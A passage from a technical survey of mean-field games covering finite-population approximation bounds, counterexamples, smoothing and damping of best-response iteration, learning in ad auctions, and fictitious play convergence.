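With ten states and a million players, each step adds a new error of about 0.013. After 20 steps, the bound is 0.26 if $L = 1$ and about 26,000 if $L = 2$. The second bound is useless because the distance can never exceed 2.

A bound on what a deviator can gain must also account for errors in the reward, which add up over the horizon, and for the crowd's influence on the deviator's own movements, which makes them drift from the prediction. The resulting $\epsilon$ is of order $T^2/\sqrt N$ if $L < 1$, $T^3/\sqrt N$ if $L = 1$, and $L^T T^2/\sqrt N$ if $L > 1$. In the last case, the number of players needed for a given $\epsilon$ can grow exponentially with the horizon. When players' movements don't depend on the crowd, $L$ is 1 and the exponential factor disappears.

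The bound also covers the approximate equilibria that algorithms produce. If a policy's exploitability in the mean-field game is $\delta$, a player in the finite game can gain at most $2\delta$ plus error terms of the same kind.

Continuous states and actions can make convergence slower. In a result that covers both cases, Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, measure the gap between two distributions by how far one would have to move people, on average, to turn one into the other. With finitely many combinations of state and action, the gap is of order $\sqrt{|E|/N}$, where $|E|$ is the number of combinations. In the continuous case it depends on $d$, the number of coordinates that describe a state and an action together:

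| Coordinates $d$ | Order of the error | With 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $N^{-1/2}$ | 0.01 |
| 2 | $N^{-1/2}\log N$ | 0.09 |
| 4 | $N^{-1/4}$ | 0.1 |
| 6 | $N^{-1/6}$ | 0.22 |

The last column leaves out constants that depend on the game. For three or more coordinates, the error is of order $N^{-1/d}$, because the same number of points covers a higher-dimensional space more thinly. A drone that has a position on a plane and chooses a velocity has $d = 4$, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would take 100 million drones instead of 10,000. The error shrinks this slowly because rewards may depend on every detail of the crowd. If the crowd matters only through an average, the error in that average shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ in any number of dimensions. This is the case in Cont and Hu's own example, where many firms sell the same product at a price that depends on their average output.

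Cont and Hu bound the average amount a player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, with an extra term when the players differ. But an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium limits this gain for every player. If the average gain is 0.001 among 10,000 players, ten of them could each gain 1 while the rest gain nothing. This matters in Cont and Hu's model because players may start from different fixed states, and a few may start somewhere unusual.

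### A game where small imbalances take over

Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which the mean-field policy fails unless the population is enormous, which shows that the exponential factor is not a weakness of the proof.

Each player is on the left or on the right, and half are expected to start on each side. At every even step, each player picks action A or B. At the following odd step, the player collects a reward and then moves at random to one of the two sides. The probability of moving to each side depends on where the players have just been, not on anyone's action. If half the players were on the left, each player goes left with probability 50%. Above one half, this probability rises eight times as fast as the share of players on the left, so if 51% were on the left, each player goes left with probability 58%. Once the share passes 56.25%, everybody goes left. The right side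 works in the same way. The game has six states, which are the two sides and four more that record a player's last side and action.

For action A, the main part of the reward is the share of players on one's own side divided by the share on the larger side. For action B, it is the share on the opposite side divided by the share on the larger side. Two small extra terms ensure that the only equilibrium policy is to toss a fair coin between A and B at the even steps. In the infinite population the two sides are always equal, so the main part of the reward is 1 for both actions and no player has a reason to stop tossing the coin.

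In a finite population, chance makes the sides slightly unequal. With a million players, one side typically starts with about 50.05%. Its share grows to about 50.4% after two steps, 53.2% after four and 75.6% after six, and by step 8 everybody is on that side and stays there. From then on, the payoff is 1 for A and 0 for B. At each odd step, a player who tosses the coin gets one half on average, while a deviator who always picks A gets 1. Over 20 steps the deviator gains about 3, out of a maximum of about 10.

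Yardim and colleagues use this game to prove that the gain from deviating grows in proportion to $T$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^T$. At $T = 20$, $2^T$ is about a million, but this is an order of magnitude, not a threshold. The constants in the proof are loose, and with a million players they guarantee a positive gain only when $T$ exceeds about 115. The game itself needs many more than a million players at $T = 20$, because an imbalance that grows eightfold every two steps stays small for 20 steps only if there are about $10^{18}$ players.

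As with the two messaging apps, a slight lead grows from an even split, but this game has only one equilibrium, while the apps had three. The instability comes from the rule of movement, so a uniqueness theorem does not prevent it. The finite game is also not especially hard to play well. The proof suggests that, in a long game, some policy that does not depend on time has a gain from deviating, averaged over the steps, of only about $(\log N)/T$.

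Few real systems react as sharply as this one, but some share the mechanism. In an epidemic that begins with ten cases, the number of infected people can multiply at each step, so the outbreak can be much larger if two of those ten recover early than if eight do. This randomness does not average out even in a city of a million people, because it comes from the first ten cases. The mean-field policy is more reliable when the horizon is short or when movement depends only weakly, or not at all, on the crowd.

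### Long-lived stationary games

The discount factor $\gamma$ of a stationary game sets a rough horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so that $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to about 100. If the movement rule never increases the distance between two population distributions, Yardim and colleagues bound the gain from deviating by a constant times

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^{-3}}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is the analogue of $T^3/\sqrt N$, and it can be very loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N$ equal to one million, the expression is 1,000. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, a player's total discounted reward is at most 100, so the bound is uninformative. The expression falls to 1 only at $10^{12}$ players.

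Without the condition on movement, the gain can shrink far more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.71, there are games in which it is at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$, which equals $\gamma^{\log_2 N}$. In these games, which are variants of the left–right game, a random imbalance at least doubles at regular intervals, so the crowd leaves its equilibrium after a time of order $\log_2 N$. Discounting reduces the rewards that a deviator can collect afterwards by a factor of about $\gamma^{\log_2 N}$.

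The factor $0.99^{\log_2 N}$ is about 0.94 for 100 players and 0.82 for a million. Multiplying the population by 10,000 therefore lowers this bound by only an eighth, whereas $1/\sqrt N$ would fall to a hundredth of its value. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so these factors show how fast the bound shrinks but not how large the gain is. The factor falls faster when players are more impatient, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.12 for a million players.

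### Do finite equilibria approach mean-field ones?

The discussion so far has applied the policy from a mean-field equilibrium to a finite game. Prediction also requires that equilibria of large finite games lie close to mean-field equilibria. Otherwise, a mean-field model would not describe, for example, 500 firms that have settled into an equilibrium of their own game.

On the two roads they do. When all $N$ drivers use the same probability $q$ of taking A, neither road is better than the other if

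$$q = 0.5 + 0.1\,\frac{N}{N-1}.$$

This gives 0.7 for two drivers, 0.611 for ten and 0.601 for a hundred. The finite game also has equilibria in which nobody randomises and drivers make different choices. In these, the number of drivers on A is within 0.5 of $0.6N$, so with ten drivers exactly six take A. Both kinds of equilibrium approach the mean-field split as $N$ grows.

Doncel and colleagues prove a general result of this type for policies that depend only on time and the player's own state. Suppose the number of players grows along a sequence of games, and each game has a policy that is an exact or approximate equilibrium when everybody uses it, with an error that goes to zero. Then the limit of any convergent subsequence of these policies is a mean-field equilibrium. If there is only one mean-field equilibrium, the whole sequence converges to it. Guo and Laurière cite Lacker (2016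 and 2020) and Cardaliaguet and colleagues (2019) for the well-developed continuous-time theory of this convergence, and add that there is less work on discrete time.

The result requires rewards and movement to behave regularly. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* gives an example where finite populations end up in two equal clusters that are not a mean-field equilibrium, because a function in the model becomes infinite at a finite value. It also gives a game with two mean-field equilibria. Each is the limit of some equilibria of the finite games, but those games may also have equilibria that approach neither.

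Convergence also fails when players can react to one another, as Doncel and colleagues show with a prisoner's dilemma. Players revise their choice between cooperating and defecting at random moments, about once per unit of time. If a share $m$ of the population defects, a cooperator has a cost of $1 + 2m$ and a defector has a cost of $2m$. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the only mean-field equilibrium is for everybody to defect. Now suppose the $N$ players cooperate as long as everybody else does, and defect forever once anybody has defected. A player who defects lowers their cost by 1 at first but soon faces a population of defectors. For large $N$, defecting raises the player's total cost if the discount rate is below 1. At a discount rate of 0.5, the total cost is 2 for cooperating and at least 2.67 for defecting.

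Universal cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of every sufficiently large finite game, and it never approaches the mean-field equilibrium as the population grows. If everybody starts out cooperating, each player's cost is 3.33 in the mean-field equilibrium, compared with 2 under universal cooperation. The retaliation depends on players noticing a single defector. In an infinite population, one defector does not change the share of defectors, so it triggers no retaliation. The folk theorem generalizes the finite-game result. In infinitely repeated games, patient players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. Doncel and colleagues conclude that the folk theorem does not carry over to the mean-field limit.

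In the plain prisoner's dilemma, a fixed final date removes these equilibria. Nobody can punish a defection at the last moment, so everybody defects then and, by the same reasoning, at every earlier moment. Doncel and colleagues restore the equilibria by adding a third action, "punish". If everybody punishes, everybody is worse off than under mutual defection, but nobody gains by being the only one to stop. Players cooperate for a while and then defect, unless somebody deviates early, in which case they all punish. With a long enough horizon, this too is an equilibrium of the finite game, and it leaves players better off than either of the two mean-field equilibria.

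These counterexamples matter more when players can see what other individuals do. Among thousands of commuters, nobody notices one car on the wrong road, and a rule that collapses at the first defection would also collapse at the first mistake. Retaliation is realistic in a market of twenty firms that watch one another's prices, so a mean-field model could miss the outcome altogether.

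## Why does repeated best response fail, and what does smoothing fix?

Since a mean-field equilibrium is a fixed point, the obvious way to compute one is to guess what the crowd will do, find the best response, see what crowd that response produces, and repeat. Guo and Laurière call this the pure fixed-point algorithm:

1. Choose a starting population path $\mu$.
2. Solve the representative player's problem against $\mu$ by backward induction. At the last step the value of an action is its reward, $Q_{T-1}(s,a) = r_{T-1}(s,a,\mu_{T-1})$. At each earlier step it is
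$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a,\mu_t) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a,\mu_t)\,\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a').$$
3. In each state and at each step, pick an action with the highest value.
4. Push the population forward under this policy to get a new path, and return to step 2.

Each round of repeated best response takes roughly $T|S|^2|A|$ operations regardless of the number of agents, which is 2,500 for ten states, five actions and five time steps. However, the process often fails to converge.

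In the two-road example, suppose the population starts evenly split, with $p = 0.5$. Road A gives a reward of 0.7 and road B gives 0.5, so everyone takes A. The rewards are then 0.2 on A and 1.0 on B, so everyone switches to B. That changes the rewards to 1.2 on A and 0 on B, so everyone returns to A, and the cycle repeats forever. The exploitability of these policies alternates between 0.8 and 1.2, compared with 0.1 for the initial even split.

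Starting at the equilibrium does not help. At $p = 0.6$ the roads tie, and the algorithm has to break the tie. If it picks A, everyone takes A, and if it splits ties evenly, the share on A becomes 0.5, so the cycle begins in both cases.

### Best responses jump

The algorithm cycles because the best response jumps from "always A" to "always B" at $p = 0.6$. However close the population is to that split, the best response puts everyone on the same action, so the algorithm overshoots.

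*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) proves that this problem is general. If the rule for choosing a best response can return only finitely many policies, then the map from one population path to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz, so it can be a contraction only if it is constant. The result covers rules that pick one best action and rules that split ties evenly. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a set of test games for mean-field algorithms, includes a game where the map is constant because the penalty for moving exceeds anything a player could gain by avoiding congestion, so everyone always stays put. Any solver should pass this test quickly, so it serves only as a sanity check.

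Iterating a map that is not a contraction can still converge, but larger models show the same oscillation as the two-road example. Guo and Laurière simulate pedestrians in a concert room, represented as a 15 by 15 grid with two attractions at the bottom. After 1,000 rounds, the fixed-point algorithm was still oscillating and its exploitability was high.

### Damping

One repair is to move only part of the way towards the new response. Let $\Phi(\mu)$ be the population path that results when everyone responds to $\mu$. The damped algorithm uses

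$$\mu^{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu^k + \alpha\,\Phi(\mu^k),$$

where the weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the share on A goes 0.5, 0.55, 0.595, 0.636, 0.572, 0.615, 0.553 and so on. It stays between 0.54 and 0.64 but does not converge, because the best response still jumps at 0.6. The width of this band equals $\alpha$, so a smaller weight gives a more accurate answer and takes longer to reach it. Letting the weight shrink over time leads to fictitious play, the subject of the next section.

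In experiments, the weight needs tuning. In a model of people spreading out through four rooms, Laurière and colleagues found that damping worked less well, or did not converge, when the weight was too small or too large. In the concert room, a weight of 0.01 gave a long, slow start. Exploitability was still falling after 1,000 rounds when pedestrians' movements were partly random, but oscillated when they were not.

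### Softmax

The other repair removes the jump. Instead of always taking the best action, the player uses a softmax policy,

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_t(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_t(s,a')/\tau}},$$

where $\tau > 0$ is the temperature. A high temperature makes all actions almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero brings back the best response. On the two roads A pays $1.2 - 2p$ more than B, so the new share on A is

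$$B_\tau(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.2-2p)/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1, the undamped iteration goes 0.5, 0.550, 0.525, 0.537, 0.531 and converges to 0.533, while the equilibrium is 0.6. At $p = 0.6$ the roads have equal payoffs, so a softmax player chooses each with probability 1/2, and 0.6 is not a fixed point. The iteration can only converge where A's payoff exceeds B's by enough to keep more than half the drivers on A.

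Lowering the temperature to 0.1 moves the smoothed equilibrium to 0.583, but the undamped iteration no longer converges to it. The slope of $B_\tau$ there is about −4.9, so each round multiplies a small error by about 4.9 and reverses its sign. Starting from 0.5, the share on A goes to 0.881, then 0.004, and eventually alternates between nearly 1 and nearly 0.

Combining the two repairs works. The slope of the damped update is $1 - \alpha + \alpha B_\tau'(p)$, and convergence is certain if it stays strictly between −1 and 1 for every $p$. Guo and Laurière work out this condition for a congestion game of the same form, and for the two roads it becomes

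$$\alpha < \frac{2}{1 + 1/(2\tau)}.$$

At temperature 0.1 the limit is 1/3. With a weight of 0.2, the share on A goes 0.5, 0.576, 0.584, 0.583.

| Temperature | Smoothed equilibrium (share on A) | Exploitability | Slope without damping | Weights that guarantee convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.062 | −0.5 | any |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.045 | −0.99 | below 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.014 | −4.9 | below 0.33 |
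| 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.0016 | −48 | below 0.04 |

Guo and Laurière also prove a general theorem about damping. It requires the gap between a population path and the response to it, $\mu - \Phi(\mu)$, to be strongly monotone, meaning that the gap grows at least in proportion to the distance from the fixed point. On the two roads at temperature 0.1, the theorem covers only weights below 1/18, although every weight below 1/3 works.

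### Damping does not help with herding

The two messaging apps from the section on existence and uniqueness behave differently because each becomes more attractive as more people use it. App A's payoff exceeds app B's by $2p - 1$, so the slope of the softmax response at the even split is $+1/(2\tau)$. At temperature 0.1 this slope is 5, and the slope of the damped update is $1 + 4\alpha$. The damped slope exceeds 1 for every positive weight $\alpha$, so any small lead grows until almost everyone uses the same app. A lower weight only slows the growth.

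Above temperature 0.5, the iteration converges to the even split because the smoothed game has no other equilibrium. But the original game has three equilibria, and the even split is the unstable one. Exploitability is zero there, so measuring it does not reveal that smoothing has removed the other two.

### The price of entropy regularization

A softmax policy is the exact best response of a player who enjoys randomness. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary reward, the player receives a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy,

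$$-\tau \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\log \pi_t(a \mid s),$$

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. This is entropy regularization. In a game with several steps, the player also anticipates future bonuses, so backward induction replaces $\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a')$ by $\tau \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q_{t+1}(s',a')/\tau}$. A simpler variant, Boltzmann iteration, applies softmax to the ordinary values. The two agree in one-shot games such as the two roads.

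Cui and Koeppl prove that a smoothed equilibrium exists at every temperature, and that as the temperature goes to zero, smoothed equilibria become $\epsilon$-Nash equilibria of large finite games with ever smaller $\epsilon$. They also prove that the iteration is a contraction if the temperature is high enough. For Boltzmann iteration, high enough means

$$\tau > \frac{|A|(|A|-1)}{2}\,K_Q K_\Psi,$$

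where $K_Q$ bounds how fast action values change with the population and $K_\Psi$ bounds how fast the population changes with the policy. Convergence therefore calls for a high temperature and accuracy for a low one, and nothing ensures that one temperature provides both.

The guarantee can require a lot of smoothing. With ten actions and both constants equal to 1, the threshold temperature is 45. If the values of the actions differ by at most 1, the best action is only about 2% more likely than the worst at that temperature. In practice, lower temperatures often suffice. For the two roads, the formula gives a threshold of 1, but a temperature of 0.5 is enough. In Cui and Koeppl's left–right game, where players choose a side and lose more as their side gets more crowded, the formula also gives 1, but the iteration converged at temperatures from about 0.7 upward.

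Cui and Koeppl tested smoothing on the left–right game, rock–paper–scissors and an epidemic. In each, the lowest temperature at which the iteration converged gave lower exploitability than both the unsmoothed algorithm and uniformly random play. As they lowered the temperature in the epidemic, the iteration took longer to converge and eventually cycled.

Smoothing failed when Cui and Koeppl tried it in a taxi game. The game has too many states for exact backward induction, so they estimated action values with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns from simulated experience. Most states require one specific action, so random play does badly, with an exploitability of about 35. They found no temperature at which the algorithm both converged and performed well. Softmax without damping also failed in the four rooms at every temperature that Laurière and colleagues tried, and in the concert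 room at temperature 0.1. A temperature that low smooths very little in the concert room, because a pedestrian who takes one step towards the attractions gains up to 2.7 in reward at every later time step.

Cui and Koeppl reduce the bias with a method they call prior descent, which penalises departures from a reference policy instead of from uniform randomness, and repeatedly replaces the reference with the latest solution. On the two roads at temperature 1, the successive solutions are 0.533, 0.555, 0.570, 0.580 and 0.587. They approach 0.6 because the solution stops changing only when the two roads give the same reward. In the epidemic, prior descent with the temperature raised slightly after each replacement lowered exploitability to about 0.068, compared with 0.281 for the best fixed temperature with a uniform reference. With a constant temperature, the method had not converged after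 1,000 replacements. Each replacement also requires a full run of the smoothed iteration, which Cui and Koeppl considered too much computation to combine with deep reinforcement learning.

### Learning to bid in advertising auctions

Backward induction requires a known model. If the player has to estimate action values from experience, small estimation errors can also make the best response jump. *Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this early on. If two actions are each worth 1, a rule that splits ties evenly plays each half the time. But if the player estimates one at 0.999 and the other at 1, the rule always plays the second.

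Their test case is a market for advertising slots, where an automatic auction sells each slot just before a web page loads. The player is an advertiser, the state is its remaining budget and the action is its bid. Budget and bid each have ten possible values. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's reward is the value of the resulting clicks minus the price, and the value of the clicks is random and unknown at the time of bidding. If the price exceeds the remaining budget, the winner also loses 1.2 times the shortfall. After each auction, a budget below its maximum grows by one unit with probability one half. The mean field is the joint distribution of budgets and bids, because an advertiser's chance of winning depends on how others bid.

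Guo and colleagues first combined the fixed-point algorithm with Q-learning, which updates a table of action values after each simulated step, using the observed reward and the best estimated value of the next state. In each round, the algorithm learns the values while holding the population fixed, switches to the best actions and then updates the population. The population kept fluctuating even with 10,000 learning steps per round. *A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games* (2020), a longer treatment of the same approach, also presents this naive algorithm as a starting point that needs repair.

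The repaired algorithm, GMF-Q, uses a softmax policy, with a temperature of 0.25 in the experiment. It also rounds the population to the nearest point on a finite grid, chosen so that at every grid point the best action beats the others by a clear margin. GMF-Q settled after about ten rounds.

Guo and colleagues compared the table of values learned by GMF-Q with the table from a version that knows the model. The relative difference fell from 0.21 with 1,000 learning steps per round to 0.099 with 10,000. Both versions use softmax, so this comparison measures the error from learning but not the bias from smoothing. They therefore also tested the policies in games with finitely many advertisers, scoring each method by how much a player could gain by deviating, divided by the payoff from the best deviation. With 20 players, the score was 0.065 for GMF-Q, 0.101 for a method in which each player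 responds to the others' average action, and 0.220 for players who learn while ignoring one another. As the number of players grew, the score of GMF-Q fell and the other two rose.

The convergence theorem in the same paper does not explain this success, because it assumes that the unsmoothed best response changes at a bounded rate as the population changes. This assumption excludes every game in which the best response jumps, and those are the games that need smoothing. The auction result is good evidence that smoothing stabilises learning in this game, but the theorem does not show when it will do so in other games.

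### What newer results relax

Earlier contraction guarantees for smoothed games weakened as the horizon grew. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2025), in *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria...*, obtain a less restrictive condition for games with discounting. They build a matrix whose entries bound how much a change in the crowd at one time step can alter the recomputed crowd at another, and the iteration converges if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1.

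For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a change in the crowd at the previous step carries over with weight 0.51. Changes at the current and later steps, which players anticipate, have weights 0.054, 0.049, 0.044 and so on. In an infinite game the weights sum to 1.05, so the usual test fails. But the largest eigenvalue is at most 0.83 for every finite horizon, so the iteration converges in any finite game. If the largest eigenvalue were exactly 1, a damped version would still converge.

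*Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Yan, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that in continuous time, a large enough discount rate also gives a contraction condition that does not depend on the horizon. *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms...* (Aydın and Başar, 2026) treats several interacting populations and reduces the test to an optimisation over a single variable. It also shows that updating some populations more often than others does not weaken the requirement. However, an algorithm can update values and populations at the same time, without fully solving the player's problem in each round.

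All these guarantees still need enough smoothing. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for players who care about their long-run average reward, again above a temperature threshold. In its example, users of a communication network repeatedly choose between a stable route that costs 0.5 and a cheap one that costs 0.2. A good connection is worth 1, and congestion makes bad connections more likely. The threshold is 0.793. At temperature 2, the algorithm converges in 20 rounds to a policy that takes the stable route 47% of the time when the connection is good and 48% when it is bad, which is close to choosing at random.

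Without the entropy bonus, no user would take the stable route. Congestion affects both routes equally in this model, and the stable route costs 0.3 more, while its better quality is worth at most about 0.16 to a user. The average reward at the smoothed equilibrium is 1.71 per step, of which about 1.38 is the bonus for randomness. Counting only connections, prices and congestion, users get 0.32, and a single user who always took the cheap route would get 0.42. Repeated best response would also have converged here, since the best route never depends on the crowd. The example confirms the theorem and the learning rates, but it doesn't show that smoothing is worth the lost reward.

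For weakly monotone games, the projection method of Aydın and colleagues avoids that drawback because it needs neither smoothing nor a contraction. It is slow, however, and they construct a game in which its error shrinks no faster than the guaranteed rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$.

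## How does fictitious play reach equilibrium?

Fictitious play is repeated best response with a damping weight that shrinks over time. In round $k+1$ the population moves $1/(k+1)$ of the way towards the new response, so its path is always the equally weighted average of all the responses so far. With a fixed damping weight of 0.1, by contrast, the latest response always has a weight of 0.1, while a response from 50 rounds ago has a weight of about 0.0005.

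George Brown proposed the method in 1951 for ordinary games that the same players play repeatedly. Each player assumes that the others will choose actions in the proportions seen so far, and best-responds to those proportions. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the method converges in two-player zero-sum games, and later authors proved convergence for two-player games with two actions each and for potential games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which it never converges.

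In *Learning in Mean Field Games: the Fictitious Play*, Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2017) brought fictitious play to mean-field games. They wanted to explain how an equilibrium could form when the players cannot compute it. A commuter, for example, forecasts the traffic, picks a route, sees what the traffic was like and revises the forecast. In the paper's model, all players have seen the same past, so they make the same forecast.

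### The algorithm

As before, $\nu$ is the population's flow over states and actions.

1. Choose any policy, compute its flow $\nu^1$ and set the average $\bar\nu^1 = \nu^1$.
2. Find a best response $\pi^{k+1}$ to the average flow $\bar\nu^k$ by backward induction.
3. Compute the flow $\nu^{k+1}$ that arises when everyone uses $\pi^{k+1}$.
4. Update the average and return to step 2:
$$\bar\nu^{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\nu^k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,\nu^{k+1}.$$

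In the two-road example, suppose everyone starts on road A.

| Round $k$ | Average share on A | Exploitability | Best response to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | B |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.100 | A |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.089 | B |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | A |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0 | tie |

The fifth average is the equilibrium, but the algorithm does not stay there. If it breaks the tie in favour of A, the average moves to 0.667, 0.571, 0.625 and 0.556, then returns to 0.600. The pattern repeats every five rounds with smaller steps, and the $k$th average is never more than $0.4/k$ from 0.6. From round 100 onwards, exploitability stays below 0.005.

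The best responses never settle. In every block of five rounds, three best responses send everyone to A and two send everyone to B, which reproduces the 60–40 split over time. The algorithm must output the average of the best responses, because the latest one is as poor an answer here as in plain repeated best response.

### Turning an average flow into a policy

In the two-road example, the average share is already a policy, but in a game with several time steps the algorithm has to find the policy that produces the average flow. Averaging the action probabilities of the past policies gives the wrong policy.

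Suppose that in one round 80% of the population reaches a certain junction and everyone there turns left. In another round 20% reaches it and everyone turns right. On average half the population reaches the junction, with 40% of the population turning left and 10% turning right. A policy that reproduces this must turn left with probability 0.8, whereas averaging the two policies would give 0.5. The correct rule weights each past policy by how many people it brought to the state:

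$$\bar\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i \mu^i_t(s)\,\pi^i_t(a \mid s)}{\sum_i \mu^i_t(s)},$$

where $\mu^i_t(s)$ is the share in state $s$ at time $t$ in round $i$. If no past policy ever reached a state, the formula is zero divided by zero, and Guo and Laurière note that any choice there leaves the flow unchanged. Alternatively, each player can draw one of the past policies at random before the game and keep to it throughout. Drawing a new one at every step would bring back the wrong average.

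The formula works because the flow equations are linear when the crowd has no effect on movement. Every past flow satisfies these equations, so the average of the past flows does too. If the crowd does affect movement, the average may be a flow that no policy can produce.

An epidemic example shows the problem. Suppose 20% of people are infected at the start, nobody recovers, and a healthy person who socialises catches the disease with probability equal to the infected share. If everyone socialises for two steps, the infected share rises from 20% to 36% and then to 59%. If everyone stays at home, it remains at 20%. The average of the two paths ends at 39.5%, but the policy from the formula produces only 37.0%, because people who socialise in the second step now meet a population that is 28% infected instead of 36%.

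### Why exploitability falls in monotone games

Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020) proved a rate of convergence in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* by letting the rounds become infinitely short. They assume that the crowd does not affect movement, that the game is monotone, and that the reward splits into a private part and a part that depends on where people are.

Let $u$ be the continuous counterpart of the round number, $\nu^{\mathrm{BR}}$ the flow of a best response to the average $\bar\nu$, and $r$ the rewards when the crowd follows $\bar\nu$. The averaging rule becomes

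$$\frac{d\bar\nu}{du} = \frac{1}{u}\bigl(\nu^{\mathrm{BR}} - \bar\nu\bigr).$$

A player whose own flow is $x$ receives the payoff $\langle x, r\rangle$, the sum of the rewards over all time steps, states and actions, weighted by $x$. The exploitability of the average is therefore $E = \langle \nu^{\mathrm{BR}} - \bar\nu,\, r\rangle$.

Three things could change $E$ as $u$ grows: the rewards, the average flow and the best response. The change in the best response has no first-order effect, because at the moment of switching the old and new best responses are equally good. That leaves

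$$\frac{dE}{du} = \Bigl\langle \nu^{\mathrm{BR}} - \bar\nu,\ \frac{dr}{du}\Bigr\rangle - \Bigl\langle \frac{d\bar\nu}{du},\ r\Bigr\rangle = u\,\Bigl\langle \frac{d\bar\nu}{du},\ \frac{dr}{du}\Bigr\rangle - \frac{E}{u},$$

where the second step uses the averaging rule twice. Monotonicity makes the first term on the right zero or negative, since choices that gain people lose reward on balance. So $dE/du \le -E/u$, which means that $u \cdot E$ never increases, and exploitability falls at least as fast as $1/u$. Perrin and colleagues prove the same rate for discounted games, with discounted visit frequencies in place of the flow.

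In the two-road example, if everyone starts on A at $u = 1$, the share on A is $1/u$ until it reaches 0.6 at $u = 5/3$. The two roads are then tied as best responses, and a 60–40 mixture of them keeps the share at 0.6.

### What changes with whole rounds

With whole rounds the average overshoots, as it did when it went from 1 to 0.5. The same calculation then gives

$$E_{k+1} \le \frac{k}{k+1}\,E_k + G_k,$$

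where $G_k$ is how much the new best response gains over the previous one against the updated average. In the second round of the two-road example, $G_k$ is 0.2, the advantage of A over B at an even split.

Without $G_k$, exploitability would again fall like $1/k$. Since the rewards change by only about $1/k$ per round, $G_k$ is at most of order $1/k$ times the distance between successive best responses. If the best responses settle down, the extra terms become negligible and exploitability goes to zero. If they keep jumping, as in the two-road example, the inequality gives no useful bound, even though the algorithm converges. The inequality also drops the monotonicity term, which in that example is large enough to cancel the overshoot.

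Hadikhanloo and Silva (2018), in *Finite mean field games*, prove that fictitious play in discrete rounds converges for a class of finite games under a monotonicity condition. Perrin and colleagues conjecture that exploitability in monotone games falls like $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of rounds. In their experiments with exact best responses, it fell at close to $1/k$ in two games. In one, with 100 positions and 30 steps, players wanted to stay near the population's average position. In the other, they wanted a place near a beach bar but away from the crowd.

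The conjecture fails for some ways of breaking ties. By the construction described earlier, any two-player zero-sum game becomes a weakly monotone mean-field game, and fictitious play proceeds identically in both. Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014 that in a simple zero-sum game with $n$ strategies per player, the error may shrink only like $k^{-1/n}$ if ties are always broken in the worst way. With ten strategies, a million rounds at that rate would reduce the error only about fourfold.

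### Potential games and the Frank–Wolfe method

In a potential game the reward is the gradient of an objective $F$, and fictitious play maximises $F$ by applying the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way of maximising a smooth function over a convex set. At each step the method replaces the function with its tangent plane at the current point, finds the point of the set where that plane is highest, and moves part of the way towards it.

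Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in a potential game the slope of the tangent plane is the list of rewards at the current flow. Finding the highest point of the plane therefore means computing the best response, which solves the representative player's problem with those rewards held fixed. The averaging step then moves the flow $1/(k+1)$ of the way toward that point.

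Suppose that $F$ is concave, the rewards change at most $\beta$ times as fast as the flow, and no two flows are more than a distance $R$ apart. A step of weight $\eta$ towards the best response raises $F$ by at least

$$\eta\,E_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \beta R^2.$$

The first term is the first-order gain, $\eta$ times the exploitability $E_k$, and the second accounts for the curvature of $F$. Because $F$ is concave, $E_k$ is at least as large as the shortfall $h_k$, the amount by which $F$ is below its maximum after $k$ rounds. A large shortfall therefore guarantees a large first-order gain. With the weight $2/(k+1)$, $h_k$ is at most $2\beta R^2/(k+1)$.

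Geist and colleagues then bound exploitability by $h_k + R\sqrt{2\beta h_k}$, which gives the rate $1/\sqrt k$ that Perrin and colleagues had conjectured. The square root appears because $F$ is flat near its maximum. In the two-road example, the shortfall is $(p-0.6)^2$, so at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.01 while exploitability is 0.1.

The guarantee uses a weight about twice that of ordinary fictitious play, so recent responses count more. With the ordinary weight $1/(k+1)$, the same calculation gives a slightly worse shortfall, of order $(\log k)/k$. Geist and colleagues found that both weights gave similar results in experiments. The bound is loose. On the two roads, where $\beta = 1$ and $R = \sqrt 2$, it guarantees an exploitability below 0.01 only after about 160,000 rounds, while ordinary fictitious play reaches that level in fewer than 100.

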